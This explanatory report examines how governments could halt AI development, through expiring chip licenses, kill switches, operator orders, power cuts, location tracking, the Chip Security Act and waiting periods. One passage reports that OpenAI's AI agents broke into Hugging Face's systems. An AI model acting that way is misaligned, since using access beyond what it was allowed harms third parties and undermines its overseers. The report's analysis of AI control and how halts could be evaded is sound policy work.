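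### Why website certificates now expire sooner

Website certificates offer a large real-world comparison between expiry and stop orders. A certificate is a signed file that lets a browser check that it has reached the genuine site. If a certificate becomes unsafe, the company that issued it can revoke it, but the browser has to learn this from a list or an online service, and that information may arrive late or not at all. Issuers also sometimes miss the deadline for revoking a certificate, which in some cases is 24 hours. Expiry needs no message because the browser reads the date in the certificate.

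In April 2025, issuers and browser makers voted to shorten the maximum lifetime of certificates. The explanation in the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) describes revocation services as unreliable and validity periods as "incredibly reliable". It also gives other reasons, including that the information in a certificate goes out of date. Twenty-five issuers voted in favor, none voted against and five abstained. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla all voted yes. The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* contain the resulting schedule:

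| Date of issue | Maximum lifetime |
|---|---|
| Before March 15, 2026 | 398 days |
| From March 15, 2026 | 200 days |
| From March 15, 2027 | 100 days |
| From March 15, 2029 | 47 days |

The nonprofit issuer Let's Encrypt is moving faster. Its default certificate lifetime will fall from 90 days to 64 on February 10, 2027, and to 45 in 2028, according to its *64-Day Certificate Lifetimes Coming Feb 2027* (2026). It already offers certificates that last six days. According to its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*, Let's Encrypt chose 90 days when it started in 2015 partly so that people could renew certificates by hand, since few websites had software to do it automatically.

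Petrie, Aarne and colleagues argue in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) that a time-limited license is the only reliable remote off-switch for a chip, because the chip's owner controls what information reaches it and could block a stop order.

When Wilson (2025) opened the debate on behalf of Apple in *Discussion Period Begins*, Dimitris Zacharopoulos of the Greek issuer HARICA replied that 100 days was a short enough lifetime for certificates. Zacharopoulos expected a 47-day limit to mean eight times as many certificates, with higher costs and risks that nobody had enough experience to judge. Zacharopoulos also argued that countries don't reissue every passport each year just because people sometimes change their names. HARICA still agreed that revocation doesn't work efficiently across the internet, and it voted for the final version of the schedule.

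As with passports, a chip license should be short enough that little can go wrong before it expires, and making it any shorter adds burden for little benefit. How much can go wrong in a week of AI research depends on the software doubling time, which may change.

Certificates also show that shortening a validity period takes time. The 47-day limit takes effect nearly four years after the vote. Branscombe (2026) notes in *The cross-functional communication required to deal with short certificate lifecycles* that many teams within a company have to work together to renew certificates every month without outages. A shorter period also applies only to new certificates. Let's Encrypt expects its last 90-day certificate to expire on May 11, 2027, three months after it switches to a shorter period. If a regulator began with 90-day chip licenses and cut them to seven days during a crisis, some chips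 could still run for 90 days.

The comparison is seriously limited because a chip would have to enforce expiry against an owner who wants it to keep running, whereas a browser enforces expiry to protect a user who doesn't want to visit a fake site. Experience with certificates still supports expiry over stop orders, but it is weak evidence of how well expiry would work on a chip whose owner resists it.

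### The price of short licenses

Suppose each license lasts P days, expiry dates are evenly spread, and no chip has any allowance to spare. If chips can't receive new licenses for D days, the share that stops is D/P, up to 100%. A two-day outage would stop every chip with a daily license, 29% of those with weekly licenses and 7% of those with monthly ones.

Owners can protect their chips against outages by renewing licenses early. Let's Encrypt, for example, recommends replacing a web certificate after about two thirds of its life. If a chip always has at least b days of allowance left when it receives a new license, it keeps running through any outage shorter than b days. But the margin also lets it run b days longer after a deliberate halt, so the mean delay becomes P/2 + b and the longest becomes P + b. A daily license with a six-day margin can keep a chip running for seven days after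 a halt, as long as a weekly license with no margin, because both approve up to seven days of running time in advance.

A fault at the authorizer could stop far more chips than a broken connection at one data center. If its systems went down for longer than the time it had approved in advance, every chip that depended on it would stop. If somebody destroyed all copies of its signing keys, the chips would never run again, so Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in different places.

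Requiring several authorizers to sign protects against the theft of one key, but it makes a missing signature more likely. In the earlier example of nine authorizers, weekly renewals led to an accidental stop about every two years and four months, and daily renewals would lead to one about every four months. With one day's margin, the chips would stop only if two renewals in a row failed, or about once in 40 years. That figure assumes failures are independent, but a cyberattack or a long holiday could easily block two in a row.

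Short licenses also give more leverage to whoever signs them. A government that can refuse a renewal today and stop another country's chips by next week can make a much stronger threat than one that must wait three months. Ansari expects many states to reject this arrangement, and notes that proposals to share the power among several countries lack detailed designs.

Commercial customers may also be unwilling to accept hardware licensing. Ansari cites Intel On Demand, which locked some features of a processor until the buyer paid for them, as evidence that such licensing can be commercially viable. But Intel appears to have abandoned the product, which was widely unpopular, according to TechSpot.

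A milder penalty than shutdown could make short licenses easier to accept. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues that shutdown is too drastic because it disrupts other work on the same system, and proposes slowing chips by degrees. In RAND's version of offline licensing, a chip without a license drops to 1% of its normal performance. A company with 100,000 unlicensed chips would still have the computing power of 1,000 licensed ones.

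Petrie, Aarne and colleagues suggest that chips could keep some basic permissions even without a license. A chip might still work in a small cluster, or run programs that the authorities had approved in advance, such as a particular AI model with safeguards or a common scientific simulation. Hospitals and banks could then keep essential services running through an accidental stop, and a hostile signer would have less power over them. But regulators couldn't reliably make owners update these permissions, so a loophole might stay open for as long as the chips remained in use.

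## How quickly chips can be switched off remotely

With weekly licenses, chips keep running for three and a half days on average after renewals stop. An order to switch them off could take effect much sooner. A government could send a signed command to the chips, tell the company that operates them to shut them down, or cut their power or network connections.

| Route | What must be in place | Who can refuse or resist | How to confirm the halt |
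|---|---|---|---|
| Signed command | A switch in each chip and a working connection | An owner who disconnects or shields the chips | Signed replies from the chips |
| Instruction to the operator | Legal authority, a list of operators, and staff on duty | The operator or its employees | Inspectors, cameras and records |
| Cutting power or connections | The location of the chips and access to their supply lines | The utility, or an owner with generators | Power meters and heat images |

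According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), data-center-level controls face no technological hurdles. A government could therefore already switch chips off through data center operators or power supplies, but it could not yet send a command to the chips themselves, because on-chip switches lack working prototypes.

### The CrowdStrike outage

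An accident shows how fast such a command could spread. On July 19, 2024, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers running its software. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected about 8.5 million devices. At that average rate, about 109,000 devices a minute, a stop command would reach a leading developer's 100,000 chips in about a minute.

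Recovery took far longer because withdrawing the update did not fix the computers that had already crashed. Technicians had to repair many of them by hand, one at a time. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97% of the usual number of machines were back online after nearly six days, and about 99% after nearly eleven. Those eleven days were about 200 times as long as the faulty update had been live.

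A faulty or forged stop command could do similar damage to AI chips. CrowdStrike now releases such updates in stages, starting with a small group of machines, to catch faults before they spread. A government could also send a stop command in stages, but this would be slower. If it sent the command to three groups of chips an hour apart, the last group would receive it two hours after the first.

Computers that were offline during those 78 minutes escaped the faulty update. An owner who expects a stop command could escape it the same way, by unplugging a network cable. CrowdStrike's customers had no reason to disconnect, because they wanted its updates. The outage is therefore good evidence of how fast a command can reach connected machines, but only when their owners are willing to receive it.

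Confirming that a chip had stopped would be harder than sending the command. A chip could send a signed reply just before it stopped, but if no reply came, the chip might have ignored the command, broken down or lost its connection.

### Instructing the operator

Instructing the operator requires no special hardware. Anthropic took its two models offline less than five hours after receiving the June 2026 directive, which shows how quickly a cooperative company can comply.

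Companies' own emergency procedures can be faster still. OpenAI changed its procedures after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An AI monitor now alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous, and staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). OpenAI wants to make shutdown fully automatic in severe cases. The software company MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can stop a single request, one agent or a company's entire account by blocking the credentials agents need.

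These tools stop particular agents, but a halt to AI research might have to cover several data centers. Axios notes that a powerful AI system runs on many machines, so there is "no single plug to pull". The operator has to find and stop every job that belongs to the restricted work. If the AI company refuses, the government can turn to the cloud provider that runs its chips, but that won't help if the company owns its data centers or the provider is in a country that doesn't recognize the order.

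A government could send inspectors to check that an operator has obeyed. Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if they had access to the data centers. Cameras can show that nobody has removed any chips, but to find out what the chips are computing, inspectors would have to examine the operator's records or rerun a sample of its jobs.

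### Cutting power or connections

If an operator refuses to switch off its chips, the authorities can cut off the electricity. The chips stop as soon as they lose power, but cutting it off may take time. Large data centers usually have batteries and generators that take over when the grid fails, so officials may have to enter the building and switch off the supply there. If guards or employees resist, the delay depends on how quickly the police or the army can overcome them.

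Barnett and colleagues consider shutdown fairly straightforward if a dangerous AI system is confined to data centers. If it has spread to personal computers, they are unsure whether anyone could stop it. As last resorts, they suggest research into shutting down parts of the electrical grid, into weapons that disable electronics over a wide area, and into cyberattacks. They don't estimate how long these measures would take, and the first two would disrupt nearby homes and hospitals.

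A complete power cut is the easiest halt to confirm. Data centers already meter their electricity, and Ansari notes that infrared images can reveal their heat. A partial halt is much harder to confirm this way. Training BLOOM, an open language model released in 2022, used about 150 kilowatts on average. A run of that size would add only 0.15% to the power use of a 100-megawatt data center and be easy to hide among permitted work.

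Cutting a data center's internet connection is less drastic, but it leaves the chips running. AI agents could continue their research if the code, data and models were all stored on site. The cut would also block any stop command and prevent the owner from downloading a new license.

### Combining orders with expiring licenses

An order to switch off chips works only if somebody can find and reach them. Petrie prefers a deadman's switch, which stops a chip when its license expires, because no "off" signal can reliably reach chips that are shielded, disconnected from the internet and in an unknown place. Inspectors can't visit those chips, and no one knows which power line to cut. The deadman's switch would still stop them when their licenses expired, provided that the owner had not disabled it.

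A government can use both methods. It orders a halt, and at the same moment the authorizers stop renewing licenses. Suppose the order stops a share s of the chips after h days, and the rest run until their licenses expire. If each license lasts P days and nobody has saved any,

mean delay = s × h + (1 − s) × P/2

With weekly licenses and an order that takes five hours, the results are:

| Share of chips that the order stops | Mean delay with both methods | Still running after a week if there are no licenses |
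|---|---|---|
| None | 84 hours | 100% |
| 50% | 45 hours | 50% |
| 90% | 13 hours | 10% |
| 99% | 6 hours | 1% |

The order stops most chips quickly, and the rest stop within a week as their licenses expire. But the mean stopping time can make a halt look more effective than it is. The chips whose owners ignore the order are likely to be the ones doing the restricted research, since those owners have the most to lose. If so, the research continues until the licenses expire, even if the other 99% of chips stopped within hours.

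### Saving work and sparing hospitals

Stopping every chip at once is the fastest option, but some may be running services that people depend on. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) found disruption at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals. Of the 1,098 services that failed, 239 directly concerned patient care, such as fetal monitoring and access to medical scans. Most hospital services recovered within six hours, but about 8% took more than two days.

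An orderly halt would spare essential services and give developers time to save their work. AI companies already store copies of a model at intervals during training, so a sudden stop would lose only the work since the last copy. An hour's notice would let them save that work too, but a developer that meant to defy the halt could use the hour to send its model and algorithms to another site.

Sparing essential users takes longer, because somebody has to decide which jobs may continue. If a data center has 2,000 customers and 20 people split the checking, at five minutes per customer, they will finish in a little over eight hours. Even if software is doubling in efficiency every week, it improves by only about 3.5% in that time, so the delay is worth accepting to keep hospitals running. An operator that keeps an up-to-date list of essential users could do the sorting in minutes.

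Software can help identify AI training, but it makes mistakes. Ansari cites classifiers that do this with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, which would still mean about 500 errors in 10,000 jobs. The 95% figure comes from settings where nobody was trying to disguise their work, and researchers have not systematically tested the classifiers against people who are.

Another way to spare some users is to slow the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of, say, 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The chips could still run models that answer customers' questions, since little data has to pass in or out of the group, but they couldn't efficiently join a large training run. This would probably need only minor changes to existing technology.

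A halt that spares every chip serving customers would do much less to stop AI agents from doing research. Each agent needs only a few chips, and running one takes the same kind of computing as answering a customer, so the halt could spare the agents too. The operator can tell research from customer use because it knows which requests come from its own research department, but then the government has to trust the operator.

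### Nvidia's objections

Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in August 2025, states that its GPUs do not and should not have kill switches. The company considers such a switch a flaw that hackers could exploit and the owner couldn't remove. It compares the idea to the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US encryption chip with a built-in way for the government to read messages. Researchers found fundamental flaws in the chip, and it damaged trust in the systems meant to use it. Nvidia also points out that its GPUs are used in medical scanners and air-traffic radar.

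A remote off switch creates a security risk, because anyone who stole the key for signing stop commands could shut down every chip that obeyed it. A thief who stole the key for signing licenses could keep chips running without permission but could not stop them. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, so that one stolen key would affect only some of them.

Nvidia's other arguments are weaker. The company objects to controls that work without the user's knowledge and to single points of failure, but a government could announce the switch and require several signatures to use it. It could also limit the rule to AI chips in data centers, which would exempt scanners and radar.

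Nvidia also has a commercial reason to object, since buyers may avoid chips that a foreign government can switch off. China's Cyberspace Administration summoned the company to explain whether its H20 chips had backdoors, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor*.

Nvidia accepts optional software that the user controls. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites this position to support software that would confirm a chip's approximate location but could not shut the chip down. Such software could at least help a government find out which operator to call.

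### Plan A's mutual halt switch

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, both countries move nearly all their AI chips to declared data centers, where each can audit the other. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the chips would eventually have cryptographic software that lets either country stop them at any time. Until that technology is ready, the countries would use cruder kill switches or keep the data centers easy to stop in some other way.

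Because the two governments don't trust each other, the plan's deal has to hold even if each side expects the other to cheat, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text. Audits let each country see a violation, and the switches let it respond. The switches would also make the build-up of chips reversible. If the deal collapsed, each country could use switches it controlled to disable the computing power its rival had added since the deal, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

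Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes a deadman's switch on the chips. American chips would need encrypted "continue" messages from China, and Chinese chips would need them from the United States. Once the messages stopped, the chips would run until the last one expired. For a faster and more permanent stop, the United States would build its data centers in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, where the rival could destroy them.

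Forethought is sympathetic to the plan but warns that even a few days' delay could be fatal. The plan holds back software while the stock of chips grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Forethought uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that an intelligence explosion would run about five times as fast with ten times the chips. If the deal broke down, an explosion that would have taken a year with the original chips would take about two weeks in 2033 and about 15 hours in 2040. By then, even chips that need a daily "continue" message to keep running could shut off too late. A country planning to cheat might also have secretly disabled the switches on its chips.

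Either government might also hesitate to use its switch. If the United States broke the deal and China cut off its chips, the United States could cut off China's in return. Forethought expects China to weigh the certain loss of its own data centers against the less certain danger of letting the United States go ahead. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes the plan on similar grounds and adds that the plan has no real procedures for making decisions. Withholding messages is at least easier to reverse than bombing a data center, so a government might be more willing to do it.

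As with chip licenses, that makes threats and accidents more likely. A broken connection would look the same as a refusal, and the country whose chips had stopped might retaliate before anyone found the fault. More countries would complicate matters further. Forethought expects that if Europe caught up, some European data centers would be within reach of the United States and others within reach of China, so neither country could stop Europe on its own.

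The two governments may never agree to the plan. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that Washington is most likely to reject the terms that would most attract China, such as access to algorithms and time to catch up. Beijing would see a deal that kept a large American lead as containment. China's questions to Nvidia suggest that it would also be wary of any switch under foreign control.

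Astral Codex Ten replies that nobody expects governments to adopt the plan right away, and that in the scenario the plan stays outside mainstream politics until 2028 or 2029. But if chipmakers started work on secure on-chip switches only then, and Ansari's estimate of five and a half to eight years is right, both countries would have to rely on the cruder switches until at least 2033.

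## How much computing a restraint would reach

Chipmakers have begun to install software that shows where an AI chip is, and Congress may soon require something similar. In an emergency, officials could use this software to find chips but not to stop them, because AI chips don't yet have off-switches or enforceable licenses.

### Finding chips with Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is free software that lets data center operators monitor their GPUs, including the health of the hardware. It can also use signal delays to indicate which country a chip is in, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. Ansari describes the general method, in which a server at a known place sends a coded challenge, the chip returns a signed reply, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that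 arrives within 10 milliseconds of the challenge can't have come from more than 1,500 kilometers away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as an optional tool for customers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* pointed out that this limited its use against smugglers. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. The requirement leaves out American companies. Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs, but that is only about as many as one leading developer uses to train a system.

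Customers may accept such software if it helps them get chips. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, quotes Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an Nvidia partner with a hub in Malaysia, who worries that new US rules will slow honest business but is ready to install the tool if that gets customers approved for GPUs. A regulator could spread a stronger restraint the same way, by refusing new chips to anyone who won't install it. This would have little effect on an owner who already has enough chips.

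Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software can't stop a chip. The company told TechRound that its servers receive data from the GPUs but can't switch anything off. During a halt, the software could help officials confirm that chips had gone idle, as long as the owner left it running.

### The Chip Security Act

A bill in Congress would make checks of this kind a legal requirement for exported chips. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compares the two and finds that the deadlines became longer:

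| Requirement | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| First security mechanisms on exported chips | 180 days after the act becomes law | One year |
| Government study of stronger mechanisms | One year | Two years |
| Stronger mechanisms on exported chips | The government must require suitable ones | The government may require them, within two years of the study |
| Rule on reporting diverted chips and tampering | 180 days | One year |

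If the March version of the bill became law in December 2026, exported chips would need the first mechanisms by December 2027, and stronger ones might not be required until about the end of 2030. The Commerce Department could act before these deadlines and could choose among several mechanisms, including inspections, company declarations, and a location signal that a chip sends when it comes online. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that the bill asks for "periodic" inspections, not surprise ones, so an owner could move smuggled chips before the inspectors arrived.

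The March text applies to chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. It would not cover an acceleration at an American company using chips in American data centers.

The Chip Security Act now has a good chance of becoming law. In July 2026, lawmakers moved to put three export control measures aimed at China into the annual defense bill, a plan Beijing denounced (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The Act is one of the three (Newsroom America, 2026, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*). On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signaled support for the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). His was the last approval needed, and congressional leaders expected to release the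 full defense bill within days (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the act in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said in November that Nvidia's own representatives had responded in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America reports that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

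Less than three weeks later, Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some customers. This supports Foster's account on basic location checks. It doesn't show that the checks would work against an owner who tampers with the chip or disconnects it, which is a harder problem.

Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027. It would require a license to operate an advanced GPU, and the license would have to pass a check before the chip could connect. This would be much closer to the offline licenses described earlier, because a chip without approval would be of little use in a data center.

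### How long installation would take

Ansari rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to working. These are the ones that matter most for a halt:

| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or products exist | Cloud companies cutting off a customer, on-site inspections, power monitoring |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Location checks by software, a registry of chips |
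| Requires R&D | Plausible, but nobody has a working prototype | Off-switches in the chip, licenses that the hardware enforces, meters that count operations |
| Speculative | No clear way to build it yet | Training runs that can't start until several parties have signed |

All the methods that are ready now depend on people who know where the chips are and can reach them or their operator. A device that stops a chip against its owner's wishes is still at the research stage.

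In Petrie's best case, a firmware license would take 12 months, which would be fast enough to help with an acceleration a year or two away. But the update has to reach chips already sold, and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that owners could choose not to install it. If regulators don't know where the chips are, they can't send anyone to check whether they have been updated.

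New hardware avoids that problem because the restraint is in the chip when the owner buys it. Petrie expected better-protected chips to take two to four years, and they would then have to replace the old ones. Suppose that from some date every new chip has an off-switch, the world's computing power doubles each year, and no old chips are retired. Chips without the switch would make up half of all computing power after one year, a quarter after two, an eighth after three, and about 1.5% after six. Wear would speed this decline, since a chip might last only about five years, but an owner could preserve some unrestrained chips by storing them or using them sparingly.

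A falling share can also be misleading. In this example, the number of old chips hasn't changed after six years, and they can still do everything they could at the start. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total, so they want governments to track down existing chips as well as register new ones.

Waiting also risks missing the period when a regulator can put restraints into new chips, which lasts only while a few manufacturers make nearly all of them. As of 2023, fewer than two dozen factories could make the more advanced types of chip. Ansari expects this concentration to weaken over roughly the same number of years it would take to develop and install the restraints. If a program starts late, a growing share of new chips could come from factories outside its control by the time it finishes.

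### How many chips would escape

The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* gives the most specific estimate of how many chips governments could find. In its scenario, the United States and China would look for large data centers, which are hard to hide, and trace other chips through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The group thinks this would locate 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten. The technology for monitoring them would take one to two years to prepare.

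Friedman doubts that this could happen on the plan's schedule. The scenario goes from early prototypes to an almost complete count of the world's AI computing power in about three years. Yet Friedman reads the plan's own assessment as showing that many essential systems don't exist and that core work on inspections and large-scale monitoring either hasn't started or isn't on track. Friedman also argues that the two governments would still have to trust each other's first declaration of how much computing they have.

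The share of chips that escape depends heavily on that first count. If sales records missed 5% of all chips and inspectors found 98.5% of the rest, about 6.4% would escape, more than four times the plan's figure. Smugglers have a strong reason to stay out of the records. The shell company in Malaysia described earlier obtained 2,400 chips in one order, which is more than 1.5% of a leading developer's 100,000 chips, or 1,500.

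The 98.5% is an upper limit on what a halt could reach under the plan, because some owners might refuse to obey and keep running chips that inspectors had found.

### Six doublings

Suppose that a halt stops 98.5% of all chips and the other 1.5% keep working. Better software can make up for the missing chips. If software efficiency improves 67-fold, the remaining chips have as much effective compute as the whole stock had on the day of the halt. That takes about six doublings, because 2^6 is 64. In general, if a share f of the chips keeps running and software efficiency doubles every d days,

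time to catch up = d × log₂(1/f)

| Share of chips still running | Software gain needed | Doubling every 141 days | Doubling every 30 days | Doubling every 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10× | 15 months | 100 days | 23 days |
| 1.5% | 67× | 2.3 years | 6 months | 6 weeks |
| 0.1% | 1,000× | 3.8 years | 10 months | 10 weeks |

Finding more of the escaped chips gains little time when software improves quickly. Each time inspectors halve the number of escaped chips, they gain the time software takes to double in efficiency. If that took a week, an enormous search that cut the escaped share from 1.5% to 0.1% of chips would gain them less than a month.

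But these times are too short if research slows down when most of the chips stop. It almost certainly would, because there would be fewer AI researchers and much less computing power for experiments. In Davidson and Houlden's median case, cutting research labor to 1.5% reduces the pace of progress to 28% of what it was if experiments keep all their computing power, but here they would lose most of it. If research slowed in proportion to the number of chips, the pace would fall to 1.5%.

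| Software doubling time before the halt | Research keeps its full pace | Pace falls to 28% | Pace falls to 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 141 days | 2.3 years | 8.2 years | 156 years |
| 30 days | 6 months | 21 months | 33 years |
| 7 days | 6 weeks | 5 months | 7.7 years |

The actual time probably lies in the very wide range between the last two columns. It depends on how much research needs large experiments, which is unsettled and which the speed of the feedback loop also depends on. A halt that misses 1.5% of the chips could work for years if large experiments are essential, but it might work for only a few months against the fastest loop if AI researchers can make do with small ones.

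In one of the more reassuring estimates, the AI Futures Project calculates that a country secretly using 1.5% of its computing power would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage, according to Astral Codex Ten. But in the project's scenario, the deal takes effect before the explosion starts. A government that orders a halt during an acceleration would face a rival with better software.

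Any software gain made before the halt shortens the time left. Suppose software becomes twice as good every 30 days, the halt comes after 90 days, and the improved software leaks to whoever has the escaped chips. The software is by then eight times as good, so it needs to improve only about another 8.3-fold to make up for the missing chips. At 28% of the earlier pace, that takes less than 11 months, compared with 21 months if the halt had come on the first day. If the software had already improved 67-fold and leaked, the escaped chips would match the original stock immediately.

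Matching the original effective compute is also only a rough marker of danger. If the halt came early, that much compute might not be enough to build anything dangerous. Or a dangerous model might already exist, and a thief would then need only enough chips to run it.

### What a late halt cannot undo

A halt acts on chips, so anything that people can copy to other chips survives it:

| What exists when the halt comes | What happens to it |
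|---|---|
| Algorithms that people outside the halt already know | They still work on any suitable chip |
| Copied model weights, the numbers that training has set | They still work wherever there are enough chips to run the model |
| Copies of the model running on the halted chips | They stop |
| Large experiments | They stop |
| Training runs for new leading models | They stop, and would take far longer on the chips that escaped |

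Copying weights is easy once somebody has access to them. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fits on a one-terabyte portable drive. According to Astral Codex Ten, *Plan A* aims to prevent copying by making data centers' outside connections so slow that sending a model's weights through them would take decades, and by searching people for drives as they enter and leave. Those precautions have to be in place before anyone makes a copy.

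Stopping the running copies removes most of the research labor, but perhaps not enough. Going by the 900-fold figure in Davidson and Houlden's simulation, if the model leaked, the 1.5% of chips that escaped the restraint could still supply 13.5 times as much labor as the company's human staff. A group with those chips would have plenty of AI researchers but very little computing power for their experiments.

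A halt would have its largest effect on new training. Suppose each chip manages 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A training run of 10^26 operations, more than most of the Claude models released in 2026 took, would then take 29 days on 100,000 chips and over five years on 1,500. But if the eightfold software gain from the earlier example had leaked, the 1,500 chips could get the same result in eight months. Even without any new gain, a group with 1,500 chips of the type DeepSeek used could complete a less ambitious run, repeating DeepSeek-V3's final training run in 11 weeks.

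Scher and colleagues conclude that governments have to act before anyone trains a dangerous model. Once such a model exists, a regulator has to control which models people run as well as which they train, which takes more invasive measures. They make the same point about AI that can substantially automate AI research, since it could find more efficient algorithms to compensate for limits on hardware.

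### Why MIRI would restrict research too

Some research could continue with fewer than the 1,500 chips in these examples, since about half of the past innovations in Barnett's study needed no more than eight H100s. If the typical requirement does reach 1,000 H100s by 2028, the 1,500 unrestrained chips would be enough for only one such project at a time, and a few failures could seriously delay a group's progress.

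The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would therefore restrict research as well as chips. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. The agreement would also ban research that makes general AI models more capable, with exceptions for safe, specialized uses such as self-driving cars.

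The 16-chip limit shows why MIRI doesn't rely on chip restrictions alone. It would allow a private laboratory twice the hardware that was enough for half of the innovations Barnett studied. It would also become outdated as software improved. Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, about five chips could do the work of today's 16 after one year, and a single chip would be more than enough after three. If software efficiency doubled every 30 days, one chip could do the work of 16 after four months. Regulators would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers, which MIRI thinks would be wrong even if it were possible.

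Sudden advances are a separate worry, because an average rate of progress does not predict them. MIRI cites an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A different approach to AI might need far fewer chips from the start.

Governments would enforce the research ban by interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and using their intelligence services. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar algorithm would be a sign of banned research. The United States already restricts the publication of nuclear research, so the idea has a precedent. But a researcher could keep a banned algorithm secret until the agreement collapsed.

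Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea" and recognize other drawbacks to their agreement. It would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up America's lead and imposing losses on industry and financial markets. Inspections could leak secrets, and a government could misuse its powers over researchers and data centers. Scher and colleagues accept these drawbacks because they think even a 10% chance of human extinction would be intolerable, and because they expect uncontrolled superintelligence to concentrate power far more than the agreement would. Someone who thinks the risk is much smaller, or that a brief pause would be enough, has little reason to accept a research ban that could last for decades. The agreement's proponents acknowledge that the political will to adopt it doesn't exist today.

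The timing of the agreement matters as much as its terms. MIRI thinks a research ban is enforceable partly because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the work, few enough for governments to track. AI systems that could do the research would remove that limit. If such a model leaked before the ban took effect, someone with no AI training could use it to continue the research on 16 unmonitored chips.

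## Waiting periods and automatic triggers

A government can respond faster if it decides what to do before an emergency. One way is a waiting period, which delays using any new model for AI research, whether or not anybody has noticed a danger. Another is an automatic trigger, which restricts computing when a measurement crosses a preset level. An expiring license works the same way, since chips stop unless somebody approves more work. With a waiting period or a trigger, officials can argue about the details while software is improving slowly, and they don't need a new agreement once it speeds up.

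### How a waiting period slows the loop

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that companies should slow down enough to build AI safely, but that pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. Among other new laws, the essay proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

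Anthropic is trying a shorter waiting period. The company has committed to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making later models more capable (Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Safety and security teams can still use the model during that time (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time (The Straits Times, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*).

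During a waiting period, the company continues its research with its previous model. Suppose the new model would do research twice as fast as the old one. In a 60-day wait, the old model does work that the new one could have done in 30 days, so the company loses 30 days. If the new model is only 10% faster, the company loses between five and six days.

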